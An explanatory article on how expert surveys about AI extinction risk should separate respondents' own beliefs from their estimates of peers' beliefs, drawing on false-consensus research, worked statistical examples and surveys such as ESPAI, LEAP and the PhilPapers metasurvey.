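# Separating false consensus from genuine updating in expert surveys on AI risk

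## Own belief, estimates of peers, and change of mind

Surveys of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) collect judgements from researchers, engineers, policy analysts and forecasters about how the technology will develop and what harm it may do. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. Among other estimates, respondents give an extinction-risk probability, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

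A respondent's own belief is their answer to a question about AI, such as the probability that it will cause human extinction. Surveyors sometimes also ask for a peer estimate, which is the respondent's guess at how a named group, the reference group, answers the same question. They can measure a change of mind by asking the respondent again after showing them an argument, a fact or other people's answers.

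Public debate often confuses people's own beliefs with their estimates of what their peers believe. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before 2030. He had good access to some of those people, but he was still guessing at their beliefs. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) instead reports the own belief of Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

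### A hundred researchers

Suppose a hundred researchers who published at the same conference each estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, then guess the group's median estimate. They then read a ten-page argument that advanced AI will be hard to control, and estimate the probability again.

| First answer | Researchers | Their guess at the group's median | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
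| 1% | 40 | 1% | 20 stay at 1%, 20 move to 5% |
| 5% | 30 | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 30 | 4% | 20% |

The median of the first answers is 5%, while the average guess at that median is 2.2%. The two numbers are comparable because they concern the same people, question and moment. The 2.8-point gap measures how far the hundred respondents, on average, underestimated the group's median answer, not the danger from AI. It would be wrong to report that "researchers put the risk at 2.2%", because that figure is their average guess about one another's answers.

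In the column of guesses, the researchers who answered 20% guess a higher median than those who answered 1%. This is the false consensus effect, named by psychologists in 1977, in which people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. The name is a little unfair, since a person's own opinion is some evidence of what similar people think. Working out how much of the effect is an error requires statistics.

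Sixty of the hundred answered 5% or more, but all sixty guessed a median below 5%, so they thought the typical colleague was less worried than they were. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but think most others do not. It can occur together with false consensus, as it does in this table, because false consensus is a difference between the guesses of people who disagree, while pluralistic ignorance depends on how far the guesses fall below the true median.

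Detecting a change of mind requires comparing each person's first answer with the same person's second. Twenty researchers moved from 1% to 5%, but the group's median is 5% both times, so anyone who saw only the medians would conclude that the reading did nothing. If the surveyors question a different hundred people next year, the median could rise even if nobody changed their mind. The ESPAI median, for instance, went from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, with a newly drawn sample each time.

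Professional surveyors also confuse experts' own beliefs with their estimates of their peers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts every month. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the panelists had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum writer titotal, shows how far apart the two answers can be. For example, a panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it does not. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Asking for a share of votes instead of a probability changes the answer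 again. One respondent, a superforecaster (a generalist forecaster with a measured record of accuracy on short-term questions), admitted that he had misread the item. The institute corrected its wording. It had a decent reason for asking about the panel, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress was, but anyone can count the panel's votes.

Asking respondents for their own belief and their estimate of their peers' beliefs on the same form avoids this problem. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of the field would agree, choosing among five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The survey defined the field as anyone with at least two papers at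 the main NLP venues in the previous three years. Without such a definition, a respondent asked about "AI researchers" may well think only of their immediate colleagues.

### Learning from colleagues and going along with them

The twenty researchers may have changed their answers because the argument persuaded them. That would be genuine updating, in which evidence or argument changes what someone believes. They may instead have given the answer they sensed the surveyors wanted, which is a demand effect. If the form had contained no argument and only told them that their colleagues' median was 5%, they might have changed their answers to avoid standing out. That would be conformity, which means moving an answer towards other people's answers for social reasons rather than because those answers are evidence.

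A move towards the group can be a genuine update rather than conformity, because what informed colleagues think can be very good evidence. Suppose an engineer has no idea whether a certain safety method will fail and starts at 50%. She asks ten colleagues who have each tested the method separately and are each right 60% of the time. Seven expect it to fail and three do not. Each vote for failure multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The four surplus votes bring her odds to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so her colleagues' opinions alone justify moving from 50% to 84%.

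The sum works only because the colleagues know something she does not and reached their views independently. If all ten had copied a single colleague, their ten votes would count as one, and she should stop at 60%. Extinction risk is a harder case than the safety method because nobody knows how often AI researchers are right about it, and many of them have read the same few essays.

So the direction of a move does not reveal its cause. Four tests help:

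1. The change lasts. A researcher who was persuaded on Monday should give roughly the new answer a month later, unless something else has come up in between.
2. It appears in private answers. Someone who says 5% in a seminar and writes 1% on an anonymous form has changed what they say in seminars.
3. It carries over to related questions. A person who now thinks extinction more likely should also be less sure that people can always switch off a misbehaving system.
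4. It grows with the strength of the evidence. A careful argument should move people further than a sloppy one, and the views of ten independent colleagues should count for more than ten copies of one view.

None of these is decisive alone, but the combination is hard to fake. People forget good arguments, so a genuine update can fade. Someone who has spent years among worried colleagues may have conformed so thoroughly that they now hold the borrowed opinion permanently, even in private.

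Few studies of AI experts allow all four tests. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 experts rate nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, and rate the statements again. The study allows the privacy test because the form collected no personal data, and the carry-over test because the nine statements covered related beliefs. It partly allows the strength test because the texts ranged from a leading researcher's summary of the dangers to a magazine piece that avoided the subject. But the answers shifted only slightly towards concern, by an amount that chance could explain, and Field did not question the experts again later.

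### Who counts as an expert

The largest samples consist of conference authors. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 ESPAI respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the 2024 wave, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

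LEAP's organisers recruit by profession. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the industry respondents work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and they are the panel's closest match to Coxon's "people building AI".

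Other surveys use looser criteria for who counts as an expert. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, two years in a relevant research, policy or government role was enough to qualify, and people could nominate themselves.

Few respondents to the big surveys are safety researchers, whose job is to make AI less dangerous. Katja Grace, in *FAQ*, her note on how she runs ESPAI, accepts that safety researchers are probably keener to take part than other people. She estimates an upper limit on their share from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which only 10.3% called a particular interest. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median extinction-risk probability as everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*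 (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, and both biases could be present at once.

How much the choice of expert matters seems to depend on the question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the AI progress forecasts of LEAP's four professions showed a significant difference, hardly more than chance would produce. The gaps can be wide on questions about risk. Field asked experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so their exact average is unreliable, but a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

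People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can be even further from AI researchers in their views. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a lightly reworded ESPAI question. The average answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The later date and the multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference, and self-selection probably explains much of it.

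Some of these disagreements can be settled by seeing who turns out to be right. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's forecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured on a benchmark from the testing organisation METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Readers can compare these with the result in January 2027.

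Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against outcomes in this way, because extinction has not happened and nobody would be alive to check them if it did. Each further year of survival fits a 1% forecast and a 20% forecast almost equally well, particularly when the forecast has no end date. A good record of predicting benchmark results is some reason to listen to a forecaster, but that accuracy may not carry over to an event without precedent. Grace herself treats the ESPAI answers as rough guesses.

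### What hangs on the distinction

Policymakers usually encounter these surveys through headlines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in early 2024 claimed, in various forms, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was a median, which need not be any particular researcher's view. Portfolio's figures for 2024 are more informative, with 51% of respondents giving the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance and 26% giving them at least a 25% chance. "Half of researchers say there is a one-in-ten chance or more" fairly summarizes what those respondents believe, as long as the reader remembers that it covers severe and permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

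If the survey had asked respondents what their colleagues think, the same headline would rest on secondhand reports. And if the share has gone up since an earlier survey, the policymaker ought to ask why. The rise is evidence about AI if researchers revised their beliefs after watching new systems misbehave. If they only noticed that worry is now respectable, it is evidence about their profession instead, and a thousand answers may contain only a handful of independent judgements.

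For a researcher with a private worry, the peer estimate is what matters. Michael and colleagues describe an early-career scientist who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects the community not to value it. The sixty worried people in the invented hundred are in a similar position. If each keeps quiet because the typical colleague seems unconcerned, the silence of the other fifty-nine seems to confirm that impression. Grace gives this as one reason to run the survey, since people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the answers show that some are. Misjudging one's peers can also waste the effort of people who do speak up. Michael and colleagues point out that such people can spend pages defending a supposedly provocative position when most of their readers already agree with it.

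## When an estimate of peers is biased

Psychologists developed statistics for measuring how people misjudge their peers mainly by surveying university students. These statistics also suit surveys of AI researchers, as long as the reader knows what each one measures. This matters because much of the false consensus effect may not be a mistake.

### The founding experiments

In *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories ending in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks the reader's opinion of the shop, reveals that a crew has filmed the answer, and asks to use it in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

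| Choice | Share of students who made it | Their estimate of its share | Estimate by students who chose otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a team | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine, not contest it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

In all four stories, students who made a choice thought it more common than the other students did, by 17 percentage points on average. Ross and colleagues defined the effect as this difference alone, but people often describe it more loosely. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviour. The students who preferred to write their term paper alone underestimated how many others shared their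 preference, guessing 67% when the figure was 80%, yet the term-paper story produced the widest gap of the four. To use an example from Ross and colleagues, someone willing to walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would do the same, but still gives a slightly higher estimate than people who would refuse.

In another of their studies, 80 students sorted themselves into categories on 34 subjects, from shyness to tennis, and estimated how many college students belonged in each. On 32 of the subjects, students gave higher estimates for a category if they had placed themselves in it. The gap was largest for predictions about public events. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of college students expected the same, while those who did not expect it estimated 35%. The effect was not significant for everyday activities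 such as watching television. Surveys of AI risk consist largely of predictions about public events, the type of question on which the effect was strongest.

Imaginary choices might be a poor guide to real ones, so the experimenters also asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Half of the 40 students asked to wear a board reading "Repent" agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of their peers would also agree, while those who refused estimated that 23.3% would.

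The pattern has held up well. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, count more than a hundred studies that link people's own characteristics to how common they think those characteristics are. When they described the sandwich-board request to 222 students at two other universities, students who were willing to do it and students who were not differed by 20 points in their estimates of how many had agreed. Researchers disagree about whether such a difference is irrational.

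### A sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that a person's own view is a sample of one from the group, so it should move their estimate of the group. Dawes (1999) returned to the point, complaining that some professors of psychology failed to see how a single observation can be informative about a whole population.

Krueger and Clement set out the calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each red or blue. Before the first draw, all 101 possible mixtures are equally likely, so each has a probability of about 0.99%. Someone then draws a blue chip. An urn with 80 blue chips yields blue 80% of the time, compared with an average of 50% across all mixtures, so its probability rises by a factor of 0.8/0.5, to 1.58%. The probability of an all-red urn falls to zero. Multiplying each mixture's new probability by its share of blue chips and adding the results gives a 67% chance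 that another draw will be blue.

The same reasoning applies if the urn is a large research community and the blue chip is the opinion that AI could cause human extinction. A researcher who holds the opinion, and who initially considers every share *p* of holders between 0 and 1 equally likely, should estimate that 2/3 of the community holds it. A randomly chosen member holds the opinion with probability *p*, so the density after observing one holder is 2*p*, and the average share is the integral of *p* × 2*p* from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Similarly, a researcher who rejects the opinion should estimate 1/3.

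Two people who reason perfectly can therefore give estimates that differ by 33 points, nearly twice the average difference in the four Stanford stories. If the students knew nothing about one another, they gave their own choices too little weight.

AI researchers already know something about one another's opinions. Suppose each researcher has heard the opinions of *n* randomly chosen peers, *k* of whom hold the view. A researcher who holds the view should then estimate its share of support as (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and one who doesn't should estimate (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3). The justified gap between their estimates is 1/(*n* + 3), whatever the peers think. It is 25 percentage points after one peer, 17 after three, 4.3 after twenty and 1 after a hundred. *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, a survey experiment, states more generally that leaning towards one's own preference is rational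 when one's earlier knowledge is rather imprecise.

This makes a gap between holders' and non-holders' estimates very hard to interpret on its own. A 15-point gap is smaller than it should be if respondents know nothing about their colleagues' views, but more than three times as large as it should be if they have heard from twenty colleagues chosen at random.

### Finding the excess

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is rational and looked for a residue that Dawes's arithmetic could not explain. In one experiment they controlled how much the students knew. After making a first estimate for the sandwich-board request, the students imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. The estimates crept upwards, but the willing and the unwilling stayed almost as far apart as before. After twenty unanimous participants they stood at 66.7% and 51.8%, a gap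 of 14.9 points where 4.3 would have been right. (Krueger and Clement themselves give 4.55, because they count the student as one of the twenty.)

By the formula above, 14.9 points would be justified for someone who had heard from about four peers. Other students imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row from an urn, then estimated the share of blue chips in it. Their average answer, 83.6%, is also roughly what four draws would justify. So people give large samples too little weight even when the samples are made up of chips rather than people. In the sandwich-board task, they discounted other people's choices without discounting their own by as much. But the twenty participants were hypothetical, and a student could reasonably wonder how typical they were, which weakens this evidence.

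A simpler check needs no formula and compares people who have the same evidence but gave different answers themselves. Krueger and Clement asked 97 students whether criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, and showed each one the answer of another student, supposedly drawn at random. Students who said yes and saw a no had one yes and one no to go on, as did students who said no and saw a yes. The two groups should have given the same estimate on average, but those who had said yes themselves estimated 58.9% agreement and the others 47.2%.

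Most surveys can't present respondents with made-up colleagues. For these surveys, Krueger and Clement use a statistic that requires only a long list of questions. For each respondent and question, they subtract the true share of people who agree from the respondent's estimate of that share. They then correlate these errors with the respondent's own answers across the questions. They illustrate this with an invented film-goer who likes actors A, B and C but not D.

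| Actor | Share who like the actor | Film-goer likes the actor | Bold estimate (error) | Cautious estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | yes | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| B | 70% | yes | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| C | 30% | yes | 80% (+50) | 60% (+30) |
| D | 30% | no | 20% (−10) | 40% (+10) |

Both sets of estimates follow the film-goer's taste perfectly. The correlation between taste and error is 0.66 for the bold estimates and −0.17 for the cautious ones. The bold estimates are too high for the actors the film-goer likes and too low for the one he doesn't.

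A positive correlation indicates that someone gives their own view too much weight. If their estimates are regularly too high on the questions where they agree, they could improve them by relying on their own view a little less. An ideal reasoner uses their own view but gives it the right weight, so their errors should show no such pattern and their expected score is zero. People who ignore their own views tend to score below zero, because most people are in the majority more often than not, which makes their own views useful evidence of what others think.

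Krueger and Clement tried this on 122 students at Brown University with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry". The average correlation was 0.16. A student who wrote 50% beside every statement would have scored about −0.18 on average, so students with a score of 0.16 were giving their own views much more weight than was sensible. Neither warning students about the effect nor showing them the true share after every estimate reduced it, although the feedback cut their average error from about 22 points to about 19.

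### Information in plain view

Nobody paid these students for accuracy, and economists tend to distrust answers given without that incentive. Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, offered money for good estimates. Sixteen people in each session made a series of choices between two options, such as taking their fee immediately or waiting a month for 10% more. In half the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected participants before estimating those of the other eleven. They gave their own choice less weight than the choices they saw, the reverse of a truly false consensus effect. In the rounds without this information, the experiment could not show whether they gave their own choice too much weight, for the reason Dawes gave.

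The payment and the visible information might each have made the difference. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, kept the payment and varied how easily participants could see the information, with 128 students in Bonn. Each member of a group of four decided whether to hold a lottery at the group's expense, then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had chosen one. Participants earned 15 euros for an exact answer. Some were told how many lotteries their group had chosen. Others were told only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number. For example, someone who had chosen a lottery and received 16 euros could infer that exactly one other member had chosen one.

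When participants could see the number, their estimates went in the opposite direction to a truly false consensus effect in all but one of the groups. When they had to work it out, their estimates were biased towards their own choice in every group. The payment was the same in both conditions, so payment alone does not remove the bias. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the bias comes from a failure to process information that takes effort to retrieve, rather than from egocentricity.

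That seems at odds with the results from Krueger and Clement's students, who saw the twenty participants' choices and still leaned towards their own. Committing to an early estimate does not seem to explain the difference. In Bonn, one group also gave an estimate before seeing any information, and their later estimates leaned no further towards their own choice than those of people who had not. Perhaps real choices by people in the same room are more convincing than imaginary ones.

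An AI researcher filling in a survey is more like the participants who had to work out the number. The researcher's information about what peers think consists of half-remembered conversations and talks that nobody has tallied.

### Three statistics

In a hypothetical survey of three communities of 100 researchers each, every researcher says whether they think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction and estimates how many people in their community think it does.

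| | Strangers | Quiet majority | Rival camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who hold the view | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Peers each researcher has heard from | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Holders' average estimate | 66.7% | 42% | 65% |
| Non-holders' average estimate | 33.3% | 37% | 35% |
| **Average misperception** | 0 | −20 points | 0 |
| **Gap between holders and non-holders** | 33.3 points | 5 points | 30 points |
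| **Truly false consensus effect** (gap minus justified gap) | 0 | 0 | 25 points |

The average misperception is the average of all 100 estimates minus the true share. Among the strangers it is zero, and everyone has reasoned correctly from what they know, even though the two sides' estimates are 33 points apart. In the quiet majority, worried researchers keep their views to themselves, so everyone hears too little worry and the average estimate of the worried share is 20 points too low. Nobody there gives their own view too much weight, since the two sides' estimates differ by 5 points, exactly the gap justified after hearing from seventeen peers. In the rival camps, the average misperception is zero, but each side greatly overestimates its own numbers.

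The Stanford stories show a milder version of the same divergence. The gap between the two sides was close to 20 points for the supermarket, the term paper and the speeding fine. But the average misperception, weighted by the number of people on each side, was +3 points for letting the supermarket use the film, −17 for writing the term paper alone and +15 for paying the fine.

The last row of the invented table depends on knowing how many random peers each researcher has heard from, and no real survey has that information. The correlation across many questions is useful in practice because it checks how respondents' estimates turned out instead of assuming what they know.

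### From shares to probabilities

Respondents answer extinction-risk questions with a probability, so they don't divide naturally into people who hold a view and people who don't. Splitting them at a threshold such as 10% would work, but it would treat 11% and 90% as the same view. A better method is to regress each respondent's estimate of the group's median on their own probability.

Both should first go into log-odds. The odds of a 20% probability are 1 to 4, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/4, or −1.39. On this scale the step from 1% to 2% counts for much more than the step from 50% to 51%, as it should, because it doubles the risk. The regression is then

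log-odds of the estimated median = *a* + *b* × log-odds of own belief

and the slope *b* takes the place of the gap between holders and non-holders. At *b* = 0, worried and unworried respondents give the same estimate of the median. At *b* = 1, a respondent whose odds are ten times higher than a colleague's also puts the median odds ten times higher.

For the hundred researchers invented earlier, who all underestimated the median, the slope is 0.44, so a researcher whose own belief has ten times the odds of another's tends to guess a median with about 2.8 times the odds. The average misperception, which is the average log-odds of the guesses minus the log-odds of the true median, is −1.01. The typical guess was 1.9%.

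Dawes's objection applies to the slope as well. Suppose log-odds in the group follow a bell curve with spread σ, and a respondent's initial uncertainty about its centre follows one with spread τ. The justified slope after hearing from *n* random peers is then 1/(*n* + 1 + σ²/τ²). When the two spreads are equal, this is 0.5 with no peers and 0.045 with twenty. A slope of 0.44 is therefore about right for researchers who know nothing about their colleagues' views, but almost ten times too steep for those who have heard from twenty colleagues.

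The surveyors again need many questions to look for an excess without guessing at *n*. For each question, they subtract the log-odds of the true median from the log-odds of the respondent's estimate. They then regress this error on the respondent's own log-odds across the questions. A positive slope means the respondent puts too much weight on their own belief. This doesn't work with a single question, because the true median is the same for every respondent and subtracting it leaves the slope unchanged.

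Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so surveyors have to replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%. They should check that the slope doesn't depend much on which values they choose.

### Guesses near the middle

People who have no idea what share of a group holds a view often guess near 50%. If everyone's estimate lies halfway between the truth and 50%, a view held by 10% of the group gets an estimate of 30%, and a view held by 90% gets 70%. Respondents can therefore overestimate rare views and underestimate common ones simply because they don't know the true share.

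Krueger and Clement's data contain many biased estimates. In the questionnaire's national sample, 21% of people agreed that they sweat easily even on cool days. Students who agreed with the statement estimated 45%, and those who disagreed estimated 29%, both too high. In the same sample, 80% of people agreed that they have very few headaches, but the two groups of students estimated 53% and 46%. Individual students' estimates varied more from statement to statement than the true shares did, but barely correlated with them (the average correlation was 0.07), and near-random guesses average out close to the middle.

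The artefact is most misleading when an analyst compares the estimate made by people who hold a view with the true share and calls the difference false consensus. In the Stanford term-paper story, the 20% who wanted to work in teams estimated that 54% of students would agree with them, which looks like a serious misjudgment. The 80% who wanted to write alone underestimated their own side, which makes them look modest. Much of that contrast would appear even if both groups had been equally unsure of the split.

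Comparing the estimates of people who hold a view with those of people who don't is safer, because both groups' estimates are pulled toward the middle. If anything, this pull brings the estimates closer together and hides part of the gap between the groups. It also tends to make the correlation between respondents' own answers and their errors negative, so it cannot explain the positive correlation that Krueger and Clement found.

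Average misperception can be biased because respondents who are unsure how common a view is may guess near the middle, and so overestimate support for rare views. A survey that finds researchers overestimating support for an unusual view about AI should check whether they overestimate equally rare views on dull subjects by the same amount. Asking respondents to choose from a few broad bands, as Michael and colleagues did in their NLP survey, does not remove the problem, since unsure respondents can still choose the middle band.

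A few guesses of 50% can badly distort the average guess when the true figure is low. Suppose the median forecast among peers is 5%, and ninety respondents guess 5% while ten write 50% because they don't know. The average guess is 9.5%, nearly double the true median. Averaging in log-odds lowers it to 6.6%, and the median guess is still 5%.

### Like-minded colleagues

People mostly know people who resemble them. Ross and colleagues listed this selective exposure among the likely causes of the false consensus effect. It can produce a large gap in estimates even if nobody gives their own view special weight.

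Suppose half of all AI researchers are worried about extinction. A worried member of a safety team has heard from twenty colleagues, sixteen of whom are also worried. Counting herself as one more data point, she estimates that (16 + 2)/23, or 78%, of the field is worried. An unworried researcher elsewhere has heard from twenty colleagues, six of whom are worried, and he estimates (6 + 1)/23, or 30%. Their estimates differ by 48 points, and both researchers mistakenly treat their colleagues as a random sample of the field. This mistake is easy to make in AI research because opinion varies between groups. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much less inclined than academics to think people overstate the risks.

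Selective exposure can also produce a positive correlation between answers and errors. Krueger and Clement compared students' estimates with the answers of a national sample, but students are not typical of the nation. In the experiment about criticism and scolding, 61% of the students agreed that it hurt them terribly, against 47% nationally. A student who judges the country by other students will overestimate agreement with the statements that students favour more than the nation does, and she is likely to favour those statements herself.

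Krueger and Clement doubt that selective exposure is the main cause, because showing students the true percentages should then have helped more than it did. But knowing that 62% of people like poetry is little help in estimating how many are afraid of spiders. A better test is to ask each respondent to estimate opinion in their own workplace and in the whole field, then check both estimates. If respondents are right about their workplace but wrong about the field, they have a sampling problem, and a table of representative answers should fix it. If they exaggerate support for their own view even within their workplace, exposure is a poor explanation.

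Two people may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. In *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, people who answered a general version of a question showed a larger false consensus effect than people who answered a specific version, and those who made different choices tended to interpret the options differently. A respondent who takes "severe loss of human power" to include heavy dependence on software will give it a high probability and expect colleagues to do the same. Someone who pictures a robot dictatorship will give it a low probability and expect low estimates from colleagues too.

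Causation can also run from the estimate to the belief. Someone who thinks most colleagues are worried may become worried, or say they are, and the survey will then record a worried respondent who gives a high estimate of how many others are worried. Krueger and Clement had a partial check on this, because some of their students decided whether to wear the sandwich board only after imagining the twenty participants who had agreed to wear it. Of these students, 43% were willing, compared with 31% of those who decided beforehand. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Krueger and Clement took it as tentative support for the view that people's choices shape their estimates. But a 12-point difference hardly proves that estimates have no effect on choices.

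## Wording and ordering questions about peers

An analyst can call a peer estimate wrong only if the question has a single right answer, and many questions about peers have several. Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Suppose a new survey asks how likely such a catastrophe is, then asks "What do other researchers think?" Respondents might answer 51%, 35%, 8% or 5%, and all could be right.

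### One item, several right answers

In this invented survey, 500 people each give a probability of 1%, 5%, 10% or 30%. Three hundred of them have published at least two papers in the field in the past three years, and 30 of those 300 work on AI safety.

| Reference group | Answered 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 respondents | 145 | 100 | 140 | 115 | 51% | 10% |
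| The 300 authors | 120 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 35% | 5% |
| The 30 safety researchers | 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 70% | 30% |

A respondent who takes "other researchers" to mean the safety team next door, and estimates that team's level of worry correctly, will appear to overestimate worry among the authors by 35 points.

"Everyone who answers this survey" is a poor reference group when anyone can take part, because the right answer depends on who sees the invitation. Michael and colleagues advertised on Twitter and handed out stickers at a conference, and only 327 of the 480 people who completed their survey met the definition of the field used in the peer questions.

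Even with a defined population, surveyors only learn the views of members who reply. The 327 were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. If 30% of a field holds a view and holders are twice as likely to reply, 46% of the replies will come from holders. A respondent who correctly estimates that 30% of the field holds the view will then seem to be 16 points too low. If the question instead asks about members who reply, surveyors can check the estimates, but respondents have to guess who will reply as well as what those people think.

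Naming a subgroup, such as safety researchers, makes it easier to picture and also changes how much people rely on their own view. Krueger and Clement describe an earlier experiment in which students gave their own answers too much weight when judging the general population or their own gender, but not when judging a group they didn't belong to. Academics' and industry researchers' estimates of opinion in industry are therefore not directly comparable.

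The question must also specify a statistic, such as the median or mean. Among the 300 authors, the median is 5% and the mean is 8%, so "What does the average researcher think?" has two answers. A question about the median can also miss mistakes. Someone who believes that 49% of the authors give at least 10% is 14 points too high, but may still get the median right. Surveyors could ask respondents to divide 100 imaginary authors among the four answers, which would show the distribution they have in mind. That takes more effort, and few people will do it carefully for a long list of items.

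Response bands are quick to use but imprecise. With the 20-point bands that Michael and colleagues used, a guess of 21% counts as correct when the true share is 35%, but the closer guess of 41% counts as wrong. Such bands are nearly useless for a median extinction-risk probability, since 1% and 19% fall into the same one. Bands of under 1%, 1–3%, 3–10%, 10–30% and over 30% would work better. Letting respondents enter any number preserves more information, although many will round to 5, 10 or 50.

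Even asking how many people agree instead of how many disagree can change whether a survey finds false consensus. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 online participants about ten characteristics, such as having lacked money for food in the past year. Participants estimated the share of Americans with the characteristic, the share without it, or both. When asked how many others had lacked money, people who had lacked it themselves gave lower estimates than people who hadn't, the reverse of false consensus. When participants estimated the share who had not lacked money, or both shares, the usual false consensus effect appeared.

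Galesic and colleagues propose that people answer by searching their memory for acquaintances in the category the question names, and that they miss some. Suppose half of a researcher's acquaintances worry about AI, and she recalls four in five of whichever kind the question mentions. She then says 40% whether she is asked what share of researchers worry or what share don't, and the second answer implies that 60% do. If she must give both figures and they must add up to 100, the omissions cancel and she says 50%. The food result is fragile, because only about six people who had lacked money answered each version. But asking for both shares takes little extra effort and guards against this possible bias.

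### The philosophers' metasurvey

Michael and colleagues modelled their survey on the PhilPapers Survey of philosophers. For *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments to take positions on thirty questions, such as whether God exists, and 931 did. In a companion "metasurvey", philosophers predicted how that target group had answered. Bourget and Chalmers explain in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey* that a field's received wisdom may depend on what most people think most people think. For example, a philosopher might drop a good argument from an article because she wrongly believes that most of her colleagues reject one of its premises.

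The main survey ran from 8 November to 1 December 2009. The metasurvey began immediately afterwards and closed on 8 December. PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy that hosted both, calls the metasurvey concurrent, but its questionnaire, *The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), was for people who "should have already answered" the main survey, which asked for their own views.

For each question, respondents entered an estimated percentage for every named position. The remainder went to "other", which included being undecided, not knowing the topic and skipping the question. Respondents greatly underestimated this remainder. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that philosophers were misjudging how their colleagues fill in surveys more than what those colleagues believe, so they removed "other" and rescaled the remaining percentages to total 100%.

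The rescaling makes a large difference for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted your choice. In the main survey, 31.4% of respondents favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one, and 47.4% gave some other answer, so two-boxers made up 60% of those who took a side. The average rescaled prediction was 60.0%, almost exactly right. An AI survey that offers "don't know" needs instructions on whether respondents should count the people who choose it when predicting their peers' answers.

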